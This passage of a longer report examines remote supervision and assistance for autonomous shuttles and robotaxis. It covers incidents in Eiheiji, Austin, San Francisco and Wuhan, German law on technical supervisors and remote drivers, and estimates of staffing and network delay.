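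The service has been suspended again since 31 March 2026, according to *まさかの休止！運転手のいない｢自動運転レベル4｣先駆的だった永平寺町の事業が休止を決断したワケ* (桃田, 2026), which describes the service as a test bed for the technology and law that the government wanted to apply elsewhere.

### Whether a supervisor could have stopped the cart

At 4 km/h a cart covers 1.1 metres per second. If a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to react, the command takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive, and the cart brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared, it travels about 2.6 metres before it stops. The supervisor would have to notice a problem before the cart is that close to it.

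If the bicycle first looked too close to the cart's path from 10 metres away, the supervisor had a little under seven seconds to notice it. A supervisor who looked at three carts in turn, for five seconds each, would have watched this cart for at least one of those seconds in about two cases out of three. A supervisor with only one cart could have watched it the whole time. Supervising three carts would thus have reduced the chance of preventing the contact, but not eliminated it.

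This estimate is generous because it assumes that anyone who looked at the right picture would have understood it. The cart touched only a pedal, so the supervisor would have had to judge a gap of perhaps a few centimetres on a screen. Parked bicycles are also common beside a cycle path, and the supervisor would have seen the carts pass many of them safely. Even a careful supervisor watching only one cart might well have let it continue.

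The supervisor was also unlikely to receive a warning. A cart can signal for help when its software detects an obstacle it cannot pass, but here the camera had not recognised one. More staff would make it slightly more likely that someone noticed such an obstacle. An automatic alert when the sensors disagreed would probably help more, because it would show the supervisor which of the nine pictures to check.

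### One supervisor per shuttle in Tallinn

The airport service in Tallinn uses eight-passenger MiCa shuttles made by the Estonian company Auve Tech. AviationPros reports that they carry maintenance staff, tools and equipment along fixed routes between the hangars of Magnetic MRO, an aircraft maintenance company. Testing began in 2023 and regular work in 2025. In August 2026 the authorities allowed Auve Tech to remove the onboard operators, and the company demonstrated the driverless service in October. Each shuttle still needs its own remote supervisor, but Auve Tech is developing a system that would let one person oversee several.

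For now, the company has moved its staff from the shuttle to a control room without reducing their number. This may still be useful because it frees a seat and lets the company test remote supervision while each supervisor has only one vehicle to watch. Eiheiji's regulators also began with fewer carts per person, but Tallinn's shuttles operate around aircraft and airport vehicles, so the company has good reason to wait longer before giving each supervisor more shuttles.

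Auve Tech reports that the shuttles have an average "autonomy rate" of 99.9 percent over about 1,000 km a week. AviationPros does not explain how the company calculates this rate, which could mean several things.

| If the 0.1 percent is a share of | It amounts to |
|---|---|
| Distance | About 1 km a week under human control |
| Driving time, at an average of 10 km/h | About 6 minutes a week |
| Trips, if each is 1 km long | About 1 trip a week that needs human help |

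Even with a definition, the figure would leave out much of a supervisor's work. If a supervisor clears a waiting shuttle to pass a baggage trailer and the software does the driving, the company could count the whole manoeuvre as autonomous. The rate also would not fall when a supervisor talks to a passenger or watches a shuttle cross a busy area.

The figure also doesn't measure safety. The cart in Eiheiji was driving itself when it hit the bicycle, so its approach to the bicycle would count as fully autonomous. To judge how many shuttles one person could supervise, a regulator would need to know how often the shuttles request help, how long each request takes to handle, how often several requests arrive together, and how often a supervisor steps in without a request.

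### The supervisor's job in German law

Germany has defined the job in more detail than most countries. Its Road Traffic Act requires every autonomous vehicle to have a human "technical supervisor", who can work remotely and does not steer. If the shuttle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a van, it must suggest a manoeuvre and give the supervisor data to judge it. The shuttle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and must refuse it and stop safely if it would endanger anyone.

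The shuttle's check gives some protection if a supervisor misreads the screen, but less if the sensors have missed an obstacle, because the check relies on the same sensors.

Section 1f of the Act lists the supervisor's duties, most of which arise when the vehicle sends a signal. The table shows how these duties would have applied to the contact in Eiheiji under German law.

| Duty | When it arises | In the Eiheiji case |
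|---|---|---|
| Assess a manoeuvre and approve it if it is safe | The vehicle proposes one and supplies enough data | Probably did not arise, because the cart was following its normal route |
| Deactivate the autonomous driving function at once | The vehicle signals that this is necessary | Probably did not arise before the contact |
| Assess signals about the vehicle's own condition and take any safety measures needed | The vehicle reports on how it is functioning | A camera that misses an object may still report that it is working normally |
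| Contact the passengers at once and make the scene safe | The vehicle enters a minimal risk condition | After the emergency stop |

A supervisor who obeyed German law could still have failed to prevent the contact, because the Act leaves detection to the vehicle and requires the supervisor to make decisions and look after the passengers. That division is sound as long as the vehicle can detect when it needs help.

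The Act does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise, but the rules on who may do the job are strict. Germany's 2022 ordinance implementing the Act requires a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma in a relevant field. The supervisor must also hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle, and the manufacturer must offer training. Many of Eiheiji's part-time staff would presumably not have qualified.

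It isn't obvious that the supervisors needed engineering degrees. An engineer may be better at interpreting a fault message, but a degree doesn't help anyone spot a bicycle pedal, and a local resident may be better at calming an anxious passenger. If the law allowed it, it might be sensible to keep an engineer on call for several services and train other people for the routine work.

In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) turned such duties into a plan for a control room. They studied training documents, interviewed safety drivers and visited routes at two locations, then worked out the tasks with industry specialists. Their plan divides the work between two roles. A fleet manager watches all the vehicles, keeps them to the timetable and takes emergency calls. A remote operator deals with one vehicle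 at a time, checks its video, data and map, and approves or rejects its proposals.

The split follows from an argument by Dix and colleagues, cited by Wolf and colleagues, that one person cannot help one vehicle and oversee a fleet at once. Each task requires situation awareness, which means knowing what is around a vehicle, what it is doing and what is likely to happen next. If a supervisor in Eiheiji spent two minutes talking to the passengers of one stopped cart, the other two would run almost unsupervised. Wolf and colleagues accept that one person might fill both roles in a very small fleet. They also doubt whether a fleet manager would know enough about a particular vehicle to decide when to stop it.

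Their plan carefully lists the tasks in the order they occur, but they did not test it with people at a desk. An operator can use it to determine what the control room must be able to do, but not how many shuttles one person can handle.

### Attention over a long shift

Operators have to rely mostly on older experiments in other fields for evidence on attention. The classic study is Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), in which Royal Air Force cadets watched a pointer move in small steps around a plain dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in later half-hours. Watching a cart follow a wire along an empty path is probably more interesting than watching the dial, but there too almost nothing happens for hours and the rare event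 is easy to miss.

Reliable automation can make this worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed. Those whose system had been consistently reliable noticed far fewer failures than those whose system's reliability had varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, volunteers noticed failures well in both conditions.

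This second result should worry anyone who hopes to save money by giving supervisors additional work. Eiheiji's project included trials of supervising four carts and of combining supervision with other tasks, according to 産業技術総合研究所. Selling tickets or answering the telephone between requests would fill a supervisor's idle time and may keep the person awake, but Parasuraman and colleagues found the problem when people had other tasks to attend to.

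People inside the vehicle also lose attention, even with a full view of the road. In *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省) counted five incidents linked to automated driving in Japanese trials in 2024, up from two in 2023, as the trials grew. One of its examples is property damage after a mistake in switching between automatic and manual driving, which it attributes to drivers who looked away or trusted the system too much. The ministry counts only the incidents it knows of, and the examples are reconstructions.

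Some Level 4 services therefore keep someone in the vehicle. 森脇 (2026) reported in *レベル4自動運転バス、千葉県柏市で営業運行開始…東大キャンパスへのシャトルバスに* that a bus in Kashiwa began running at Level 4 in January 2026 on 700 metres of ordinary road at up to 40 km/h, but that a crew member still sits in the driver's seat.

The experiments suggest a few rules for a control room. Supervisors should change places or take a break about every half-hour, if a second person can relieve them. The screen should bring a cart to the front when its sensors give conflicting readings or it brakes for no clear reason, instead of always showing nine equally prominent pictures. An operator could also occasionally insert harmless test events to check that supervisors still notice them, as airport security staff do with images of weapons in luggage.

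### How many shuttles one person can supervise

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain measured how an operator's performance changes as the number of vehicles rises. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16, both performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. The results suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

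If each shuttle needs help four times an hour, for 90 seconds each time, it occupies a supervisor for six minutes an hour, or 10 percent of the time. Three shuttles would take up 30 percent, and seven would reach the 70 percent limit. If better software cut the requests to one an hour, a supervisor could handle 28 shuttles before reaching it. On this evidence, three carts on a closed path were well within one person's capacity, and the hope of Japan's digital council that one person will eventually watch dozens does not look absurd.

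However, the calculation covers only the time a supervisor spends answering requests. If Auve Tech's 0.1 percent is a share of driving time and accounts for all the supervisor's work, the calculation implies that one person could look after 700 shuttles, but nobody could know what was happening around so many vehicles.

The average also doesn't reflect the worst moments, when a storm, a power cut or a mobile network failure can stop every shuttle at the same time. The German duty to contact passengers "at once" would then apply to all of them. If one supervisor speaks to the passengers in each shuttle for two minutes, those in the last of three shuttles wait four minutes, and those in the last of 28 wait 54. A recorded announcement to every shuttle would help most passengers, but not one who had fallen and needed an ambulance. Large robotaxi fleets have already had trouble with queues of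 requests, as Waymo did in San Francisco. An operator should therefore set its staffing by the number of shuttles that could need help at the same time, and have extra people on call, even if they are idle on most days.

Whether one person should supervise many shuttles depends mainly on the supervisor's task. One person can answer requests from a fairly large fleet if each shuttle has already stopped safely, because a late answer mostly causes delay. But if the supervisor has to watch for hazards that the software has missed, even one vehicle is hard to monitor well over a long shift, and each extra vehicle leaves less time to look at the others. A regulator could reasonably allow more shuttles per supervisor only after the operator has shown, with the vehicles' own records, that supervisors almost never have to step in without a request. The staged approvals in Eiheiji are a good model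 for this.

The savings also depend on who else is on duty. Eiheiji said in an award application, *推薦調書（実装部門）*, that having one supervisor for three carts held down the cost of drivers. Three carts with drivers need three people, and Eiheiji's minimum crew was two, so the town saved one person in three. With six carts and the same crew, it would save four in six, if the person on call could still reach any cart quickly.

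But few passengers used the carts. The service carried about 27 people a day between May and September 2023, and adults paid 100 yen each, so fares brought in at most about 2,700 yen a day. If two part-time workers each earned 1,000 yen an hour for a five-hour day, their wages alone would be almost four times that. In a Jiji Press report carried by Arab News, an official of the operating company said the fare was "not nearly enough to cover our operating costs". Assigning a fourth or fifth cart to the same supervisor would not have closed that gap unless more people wanted to ride.

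## Waymo's remote assistants, a wrong answer in Austin and a queue in San Francisco

In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer questions from the cars' software but, unlike the supervisors in Eiheiji, do not watch the vehicles continuously. No shuttle fleet has comparable public records of this work, so the evidence here comes from robotaxis.

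### A school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs that require other drivers to stop, were extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

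The software had at first correctly stopped the car, as Texas law requires, in clear daylight while other drivers went past. It could have stayed stopped. The arms were still out when the car moved off, so the answer was wrong both when the assistant gave it and when the software acted on it.

### What a log of the exchange must hold

The NTSB investigation is still open, and the agency has not explained why the assistant said no. An investigator would need five things from the log to assign responsibility for the error.

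| Log entry | What it would settle | What the NTSB has published |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Which vehicle "this" referred to, and how the screen marked it | The wording |
| The video shown | Whether the lights and stop arms were visible to the assistant | Nothing |
| The age of the video | Whether the assistant saw the current scene or an earlier one | Nothing |
| The answer | Who gave it, when, and after how long a look | "No", from Novi |
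| The software's decision | What the software had detected itself, and why it accepted the answer | That the car drove on |

The wording may have been part of the problem because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could have answered either. Two separate buttons would remove that ambiguity.

The log must contain the pictures on the assistant's screen, because the car's own recording may be sharper or show more. Flashing lights are especially hard to capture, because a strobe lit for a tenth of every second will look dark in nine out of ten still pictures. A stop arm stays out, but a passing car can hide it for a moment, and three cars had just driven between the Waymo car and the bus.

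To establish the age of the video, the system has to store when the camera took each picture and when the screen displayed it. The normal delay on a connection within the United States is a fraction of a second, too short to explain the wrong answer in Austin, but a frozen picture could be much older.

With these entries, an investigator could work out which errors occurred. If the picture was clear and current, the assistant misread it, and the investigator would next examine the training, the screen layout and the number of other requests waiting. If the picture had frozen, the fault lay in the video link or in the software that should have warned the assistant. If the car's software had rated the signals as almost certainly active but still accepted the assistant's answer, the rule for accepting answers was wrong. More than one of these errors could have occurred.

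Some companies already keep part of this record. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that it starts recording as soon as an assistant opens the software for answering requests, and links each session to the assistant's user ID. To complete the record, the truck would also have to store what its software did with the advice. The EU's list of 17 events covers a shuttle's requests and the supervisor's replies, but not the video.

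Storage is not a serious obstacle. One minute of video at 2 megabits per second takes up 15 megabytes, so a shuttle that requests help 20 times a day, with one minute of video each time, would need 300 megabytes a day.

### The recall and the incidents that followed

A month before the Austin incident, Waymo had recalled its software for a different fault. From September 2025, some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then moved off too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The software misidentified the waiting car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

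Waymo had received at least four more violations in Austin by the time the NTSB opened its investigation in January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The school district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo had refused.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody seeing the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that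 Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas the reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents, and the exchange in Austin shows why it would need the assistance logs. If the software moved off without requesting assistance, the update was incomplete. If assistants gave wrong answers, Waymo has to change its control room procedures or how the software uses an answer. An update that only stops the software from taking into account whether it is blocking the bus would not help in that case.

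Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers. He also praised the school district's reported success in reducing human drivers' violations, which had exceeded 10,000 a year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars do perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Neither comparison comes with enough data to check it. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses each group encountered, and Waymo said only that its cars encounter thousands a week across the country.

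### Advice that software can check for itself

Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies in February 2026, and his office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Every company assured him that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote more cautiously that its software "can also reject" suggestions if it determines that doing so is appropriate.

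Markey's office argued that the Austin incident casts doubt on the assurance. It does for Waymo, whose software could have rejected the answer but did not. The incident is weaker evidence about the other six companies, whose software may handle answers differently.

Software can check some of a remote assistant's advice, such as advice that depends on distance and speed, which lidar and radar measure well. If an assistant suggests a path around a parked van, the software can measure the gap, look for oncoming traffic and refuse if the path is not clear. It can make similar checks before the vehicle crosses a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

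Advice about what something is or means is much harder for software to check. In Austin, the software requested help because its own reading of the school bus's signals was uncertain, so it had no better source to check the reply against. The same applies when an assistant calls a plastic bag harmless or explains a police officer's hand signal that the software cannot interpret. A collision check would not have helped in Austin either, because the lane past the bus was probably clear and the danger was that a child might step into it a moment later.

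The software can still treat an answer as evidence instead of as a final decision. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 times in 100. If the assistant says "No", the probability that the signals are nevertheless active is:

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

One chance in six is far too high when children may be crossing. If a second assistant also says "No", and the two make their mistakes independently, the probability falls to about 0.4 percent. In practice it would fall less, because two people looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake.

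The two possible errors also have very different consequences. A car that waits needlessly behind a bus loses perhaps a minute, so it makes sense to accept a "Yes" from one assistant but to ask for a second opinion on a "No", or to wait until the bus leaves. The operator of a shuttle on a fixed route knows where the school stops are, so it could set this rule for each of them in advance.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

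All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. Aurora replied that the frequency varies and that it was confident in its procedures. May Mobility, which runs small driverless fleets for transit authorities and others, wrote that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves. It added that figures from different companies are not comparable and could mislead.

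The second objection has some merit, as the undefined "autonomy rate" in Tallinn shows, but a regulator can solve this by setting a definition. California has already done so for stoppages, which it counts if they last at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Without request rates, nobody outside the companies can judge whether they have enough staff.

Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. At the other companies, every assistant had a US licence except a few at Motional who could not get one because of a disability. Waymo said it checks all its agents' driving records and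 criminal history, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant in the Austin case had a US licence. The assistant worked in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against overseas staff, and a missing licence is unlikely to explain it. An American licence is also a rather weak safeguard for this work, because passing the test in Michigan does not show knowledge of Texas law. It would be more useful to test assistants on the rules of each city they serve and measure how often they answer wrongly.

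The companies also give their assistants different powers. Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only a US-based team that deals with crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Aurora's and May Mobility's assistants cannot drive the vehicles at all. Aurora has its staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks and restricts personal phones. The finding that attention declines within half an hour comes from people who watched for rare events. It applies less directly to assistants answering questions, but 12 hours is still a long time to keep making judgements.

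No federal standard covers this work. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing a bill with rules on assistants' location, qualifications and reporting.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes the software sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer.

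Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said the cars had no notable trouble with the signals in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to their depot because its own premises had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, replies took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

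Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, totalling at least 53 hours. It had at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to collect the remaining vehicles. Waymo noted that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Several later accounts, including one from the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo had only about half that many cars in the area.

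Waymo said in an earlier blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the software could usually cope with them, but it does not show how often a car needed an assistant's confirmation first.

City records give a different view of the same evening. The municipal transport agency collected them from the police, the fire department and the emergency call centre in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. Three of the incidents affected the fire department directly:

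- Firefighters sent to the burning substation at 2.18 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it.
- A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance dispatched at 5.14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another blocked a fire engine or similar unit on its way to a building fire shortly after 5.30 p.m.

The first of these happened almost three hours before the surge that Waymo described, although the car may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal. Most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency believes the real number was higher because its staff prioritized their other work over paperwork.

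Emergency dispatchers could not get through either. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, the dispatchers had about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual to answer. The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

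At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" but could not say how many extra staff the company had hired, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the main problem, because each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do, and the design worked until too many cars needed help at the same time.

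### How the queue builds up

A calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Waymo does not publish its request rate, but if each of its 3,000 cars sent one request an hour and an assistant needed one minute to answer it, the requests would take 3,000 minutes of work an hour. Seventy assistants can work 4,200 minutes in an hour.

| | Normal hour | Requests double |
|---|---|---|
| Work requested | 3,000 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
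| Work available | 4,200 minutes | 4,200 minutes |
| Difference | 1,200 minutes spare | 1,800 minutes unserved |

In the normal hour, assistants are busy 71 percent of the time, about the level at which performance declined in Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment. If requests double and stay at that level, the backlog grows by 1,800 minutes of work each hour. After the first hour, a new request would wait about 26 minutes.

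The queue would eventually stop growing, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send another question. In this example it levels off when 2,100 cars are still moving, because at two requests an hour each they produce exactly the 4,200 requests an hour that the assistants can handle. The other 900 cars, almost a third of the fleet, are standing still for about 13 minutes at a time. The assistants are fully occupied and answering as fast as ever, so a count of answered requests would not reveal the problem.

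The 829 cars in San Francisco could have caused such a surge on their own. If the rest of the fleet kept to one request an hour, each of the 829 would have had to send 4.6 an hour, or one every 13 minutes, which is quite plausible in a district full of traffic signals that had gone dark. If all the requests went into one queue, cars in other cities would have waited too.

More staff would help, but the main difficulty was probably that the requests came too close together, rather than the average workload. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, the 1,200 spare minutes an hour in this example would have allowed almost two minutes for each between noon and 11 p.m. Requests continued after Waymo suspended the service, because the cars still had to reach a parking place or depot through streets with no working signals. This may explain why the reports to the city peaked after 6 p.m.

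These figures are only illustrative, because not all 3,000 cars are on the road at the same time, the 70 assistants include the team that handles crashes, and the staffing figure dates from two months after the power cut. Waymo's director of product management said at the hearing that the company can add assistants as demand rises, and that their location had made no difference on the evening of the power cut.

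Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a district as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Reducing questions is likely to work better than hiring more assistants, especially as the company grows. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) cites reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At the assumed rate, that fleet would need about 480 assistants on duty to keep each assistant busy no more than 70 percent of the time.

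Cars can safely ask remote assistants fewer questions only if their software acts sensibly without an answer. A car should stay put beside a school bus, but if it is in the middle of a junction, where waiting blocks ambulances, it should cross carefully or at least clear the junction. Aurora says its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if nobody replies. A shuttle operator could set a time limit for replies and mark places on the map where a shuttle may wait without blocking anyone.

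The order in which remote assistants answer the cars also matters. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another. Answering a car at the back of such a jam doesn't help until the car in front has moved. Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a system to put urgent problems first, which should help if it considers where the cars are, not only how long they have waited.

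### A fleet stopped in Wuhan

A fleet can also stop because of a fault that all its cars share. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m. and said that nobody was injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some passengers were stranded in the middle of the road. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The police blamed a "system failure", but the cause was still under investigation the next day.

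If that account is correct, extra remote assistants might have made little difference. They can answer a question only if the car's software and connection are working. In Wuhan, police, traffic officials and Apollo Go staff had to go to the cars. A shuttle operator needs people who can go to several vehicles at once, whereas Eiheiji's minimum crew had only one person free to go out.

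## Driving a shuttle from a distance at Düsseldorf Airport

In a pilot project at Düsseldorf Airport in the summer of 2026, a person in a control centre steered and braked passenger vans over the mobile network. Waymo's assistants, by contrast, answer questions while the car's software drives. The Düsseldorf vans are not autonomous shuttles, because a human drives them. But some shuttle operators also want staff to drive remotely when the software gets stuck, and they would face the same problems of delay and lost connections.

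### Two vans and a 2.5-kilometre route

The German arms and technology group Rheinmetall announced the project in March with its subsidiary MIRA, which develops the remote driving system, and Rheinbahn, the city's public transport company (Rheinmetall, 2026). They planned to start in May but began in July. According to Rheinmetall's *Teleoperated shuttles begin real-world testing* (2026), the vans offered free rides between the airport's railway station and the terminals, with three stops on the way. The timetable ran from 13 July to 28 August, for four hours each weekday, with a departure every 30 to 40 minutes. The control centre was on the EUREF Campus, a business park next to the station.

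The drivers were certified for remote driving, and a trained safety operator rode in each van and could take over at any time. According to von Dewitz in *Meilenstein-Projekt am Düsseldorfer Flughafen*, the remote driver watched the road on several monitors and could switch to the other van after bringing the first to its destination. Remote driving could save labour this way because a van waiting at a stop needs no driver. At an average of 15 km/h, the 2.5-kilometre trip takes 10 minutes, so one driver could serve both vans with time to spare. During the pilot, however, the two vans needed two safety operators and a remote driver, one more person than two ordinary vans would need.

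The partners do not appear to have published any results by early December. MIRA's *Bringing teleoperation to the real world* lists questions about reliability, passengers' and drivers' experience, and the value to transport companies, but does not answer them. The timetable allowed for perhaps 200 to 300 departures. Even if no safety operator had to intervene, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one intervention in 100 trips, which is far too high for a van with nobody on board to take over. It would help if the partners published the number of interventions, lost connections and long delays, and the distance driven.

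### What German law allows

In 2025, Wolf and colleagues described remote driving as prohibited in Germany. A regulation published that July, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), permits it from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. MIRA's chief executive, Win Neidlinger, told von Dewitz that the Düsseldorf vans' permit was instead based on older rules, which required a safety driver on board. Authorities can grant exemptions under those rules until the end of 2026, after which the new regulation takes precedence.

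Under the new regulation, the vehicle's keeper needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and a separate approval from the state authority for the roads the vehicle will use. The state authority can require a safety driver for a time, or bar passengers. A vehicle may not exceed 80 km/h under remote control.

The person driving the shuttle remotely is legally its driver, unlike the technical supervisor of an autonomous vehicle. Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years without a break, and meet the health standards for drivers who carry passengers. They take a breath test for alcohol before each shift, and a device at the desk continuously checks that they are present and attentive. They may drive only one vehicle at a time, but can switch between vehicles, as planned in Düsseldorf. Both the driver and the equipment must be in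 Germany.

The regulation also requires the system to store network data, including latency, throughout every remote drive. It must keep speed, acceleration, commands and other data from 10 seconds before to 10 seconds after a fault, accident or near-accident, and when the vehicle leaves its lane because of delay. The keeper must give the data to people who need them to pursue or defend a claim after an accident. This helps injured passengers, who have no such right under the EU recording rule. The keeper must also commission independent research on the vehicle's safety and its effect on the remote drivers, with interim reports every year. These duties come with permits under the new regulation, so they would not automatically have applied in Düsseldorf.

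### From the camera to the brake

When a pedestrian steps in front of a remotely driven van, it takes time for the information to reach the control centre and for a command to travel back.

| Step | What happens | Where delay arises |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | It takes the next picture | At 30 pictures a second, up to 33 milliseconds pass before the next one |
| Encoder | A computer compresses the video | Computing time |
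| Network, outward | The van sends the video to the control centre | Waiting for radio capacity, resending lost data, distance |
| Decoder and screen | A computer unpacks and shows the picture | Computing time, any buffer that smooths the video, and up to 17 milliseconds for a screen that refreshes 60 times a second |
| Driver | The driver notices the pedestrian and presses the pedal | Often about a second |
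| Network, return | The control centre sends the command | Usually less than outward, because a command is much smaller than video |
| Brake | The van's brakes respond | Time for the braking force to build up |

Under the German regulation, the time from taking a picture to showing it in full, plus the time for a command to reach the brake or steering mechanism, may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the driver slows down. This limit excludes the driver's reaction time and the time the mechanism takes to respond.

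*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared a remote driver's steering commands with the vehicle's actual steering over about 250 seconds of driving. The paper reports that the delay was generally low but reached 750 milliseconds, and it attributes the steering response largely to the vehicle rather than the network. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle travels 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, so a van could meet the German limit and still respond too late in a tight bend.

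An ordinary mobile network may not meet the limit either. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), people drove a one-tenth-scale vehicle over 4G with a steering wheel and pedals. Signals took about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the driver and 100 milliseconds in the other direction, for a total of about 400 milliseconds, twice the German limit.

### How far the van travels

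Motional, an American robotaxi company, reports average delays of 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to its staff and 80 milliseconds back. Its staff assist the vehicles, but the figures show what the same delays would mean for a remote driver. At 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, the vehicle covers this distance during the delay:

5.6 m/s × (0.30 s + 0.08 s) ≈ 2.1 m

The table adds a reaction time of one second and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared.

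| | 20 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the network delay | 2.1 m | 5.3 m |
| Distance during the driver's reaction | 5.6 m | 13.9 m |
| Total before braking begins | 7.7 m | 19.2 m |
| Braking distance | 6.2 m | 38.6 m |
| Total stopping distance | about 14 m | about 58 m |

The shuttle travels further during the driver's reaction time than during the network delay, but a driver on board needs time to react too, so remote driving adds the 2.1 metres travelled during the delay. If a pedestrian appears just far enough ahead for a driver on board to stop in time, a shuttle with an equally quick remote driver would hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. If the shuttle were travelling at 50 km/h before braking, the impact speed would be about 18 km/h.

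Automatic emergency braking can reduce this risk because it works inside the vehicle without waiting for the network. The German regulation requires it, and it must be separate from the system that stops the vehicle when the connection fails. It will not help with every hazard, since its sensors can also miss a pedestrian.

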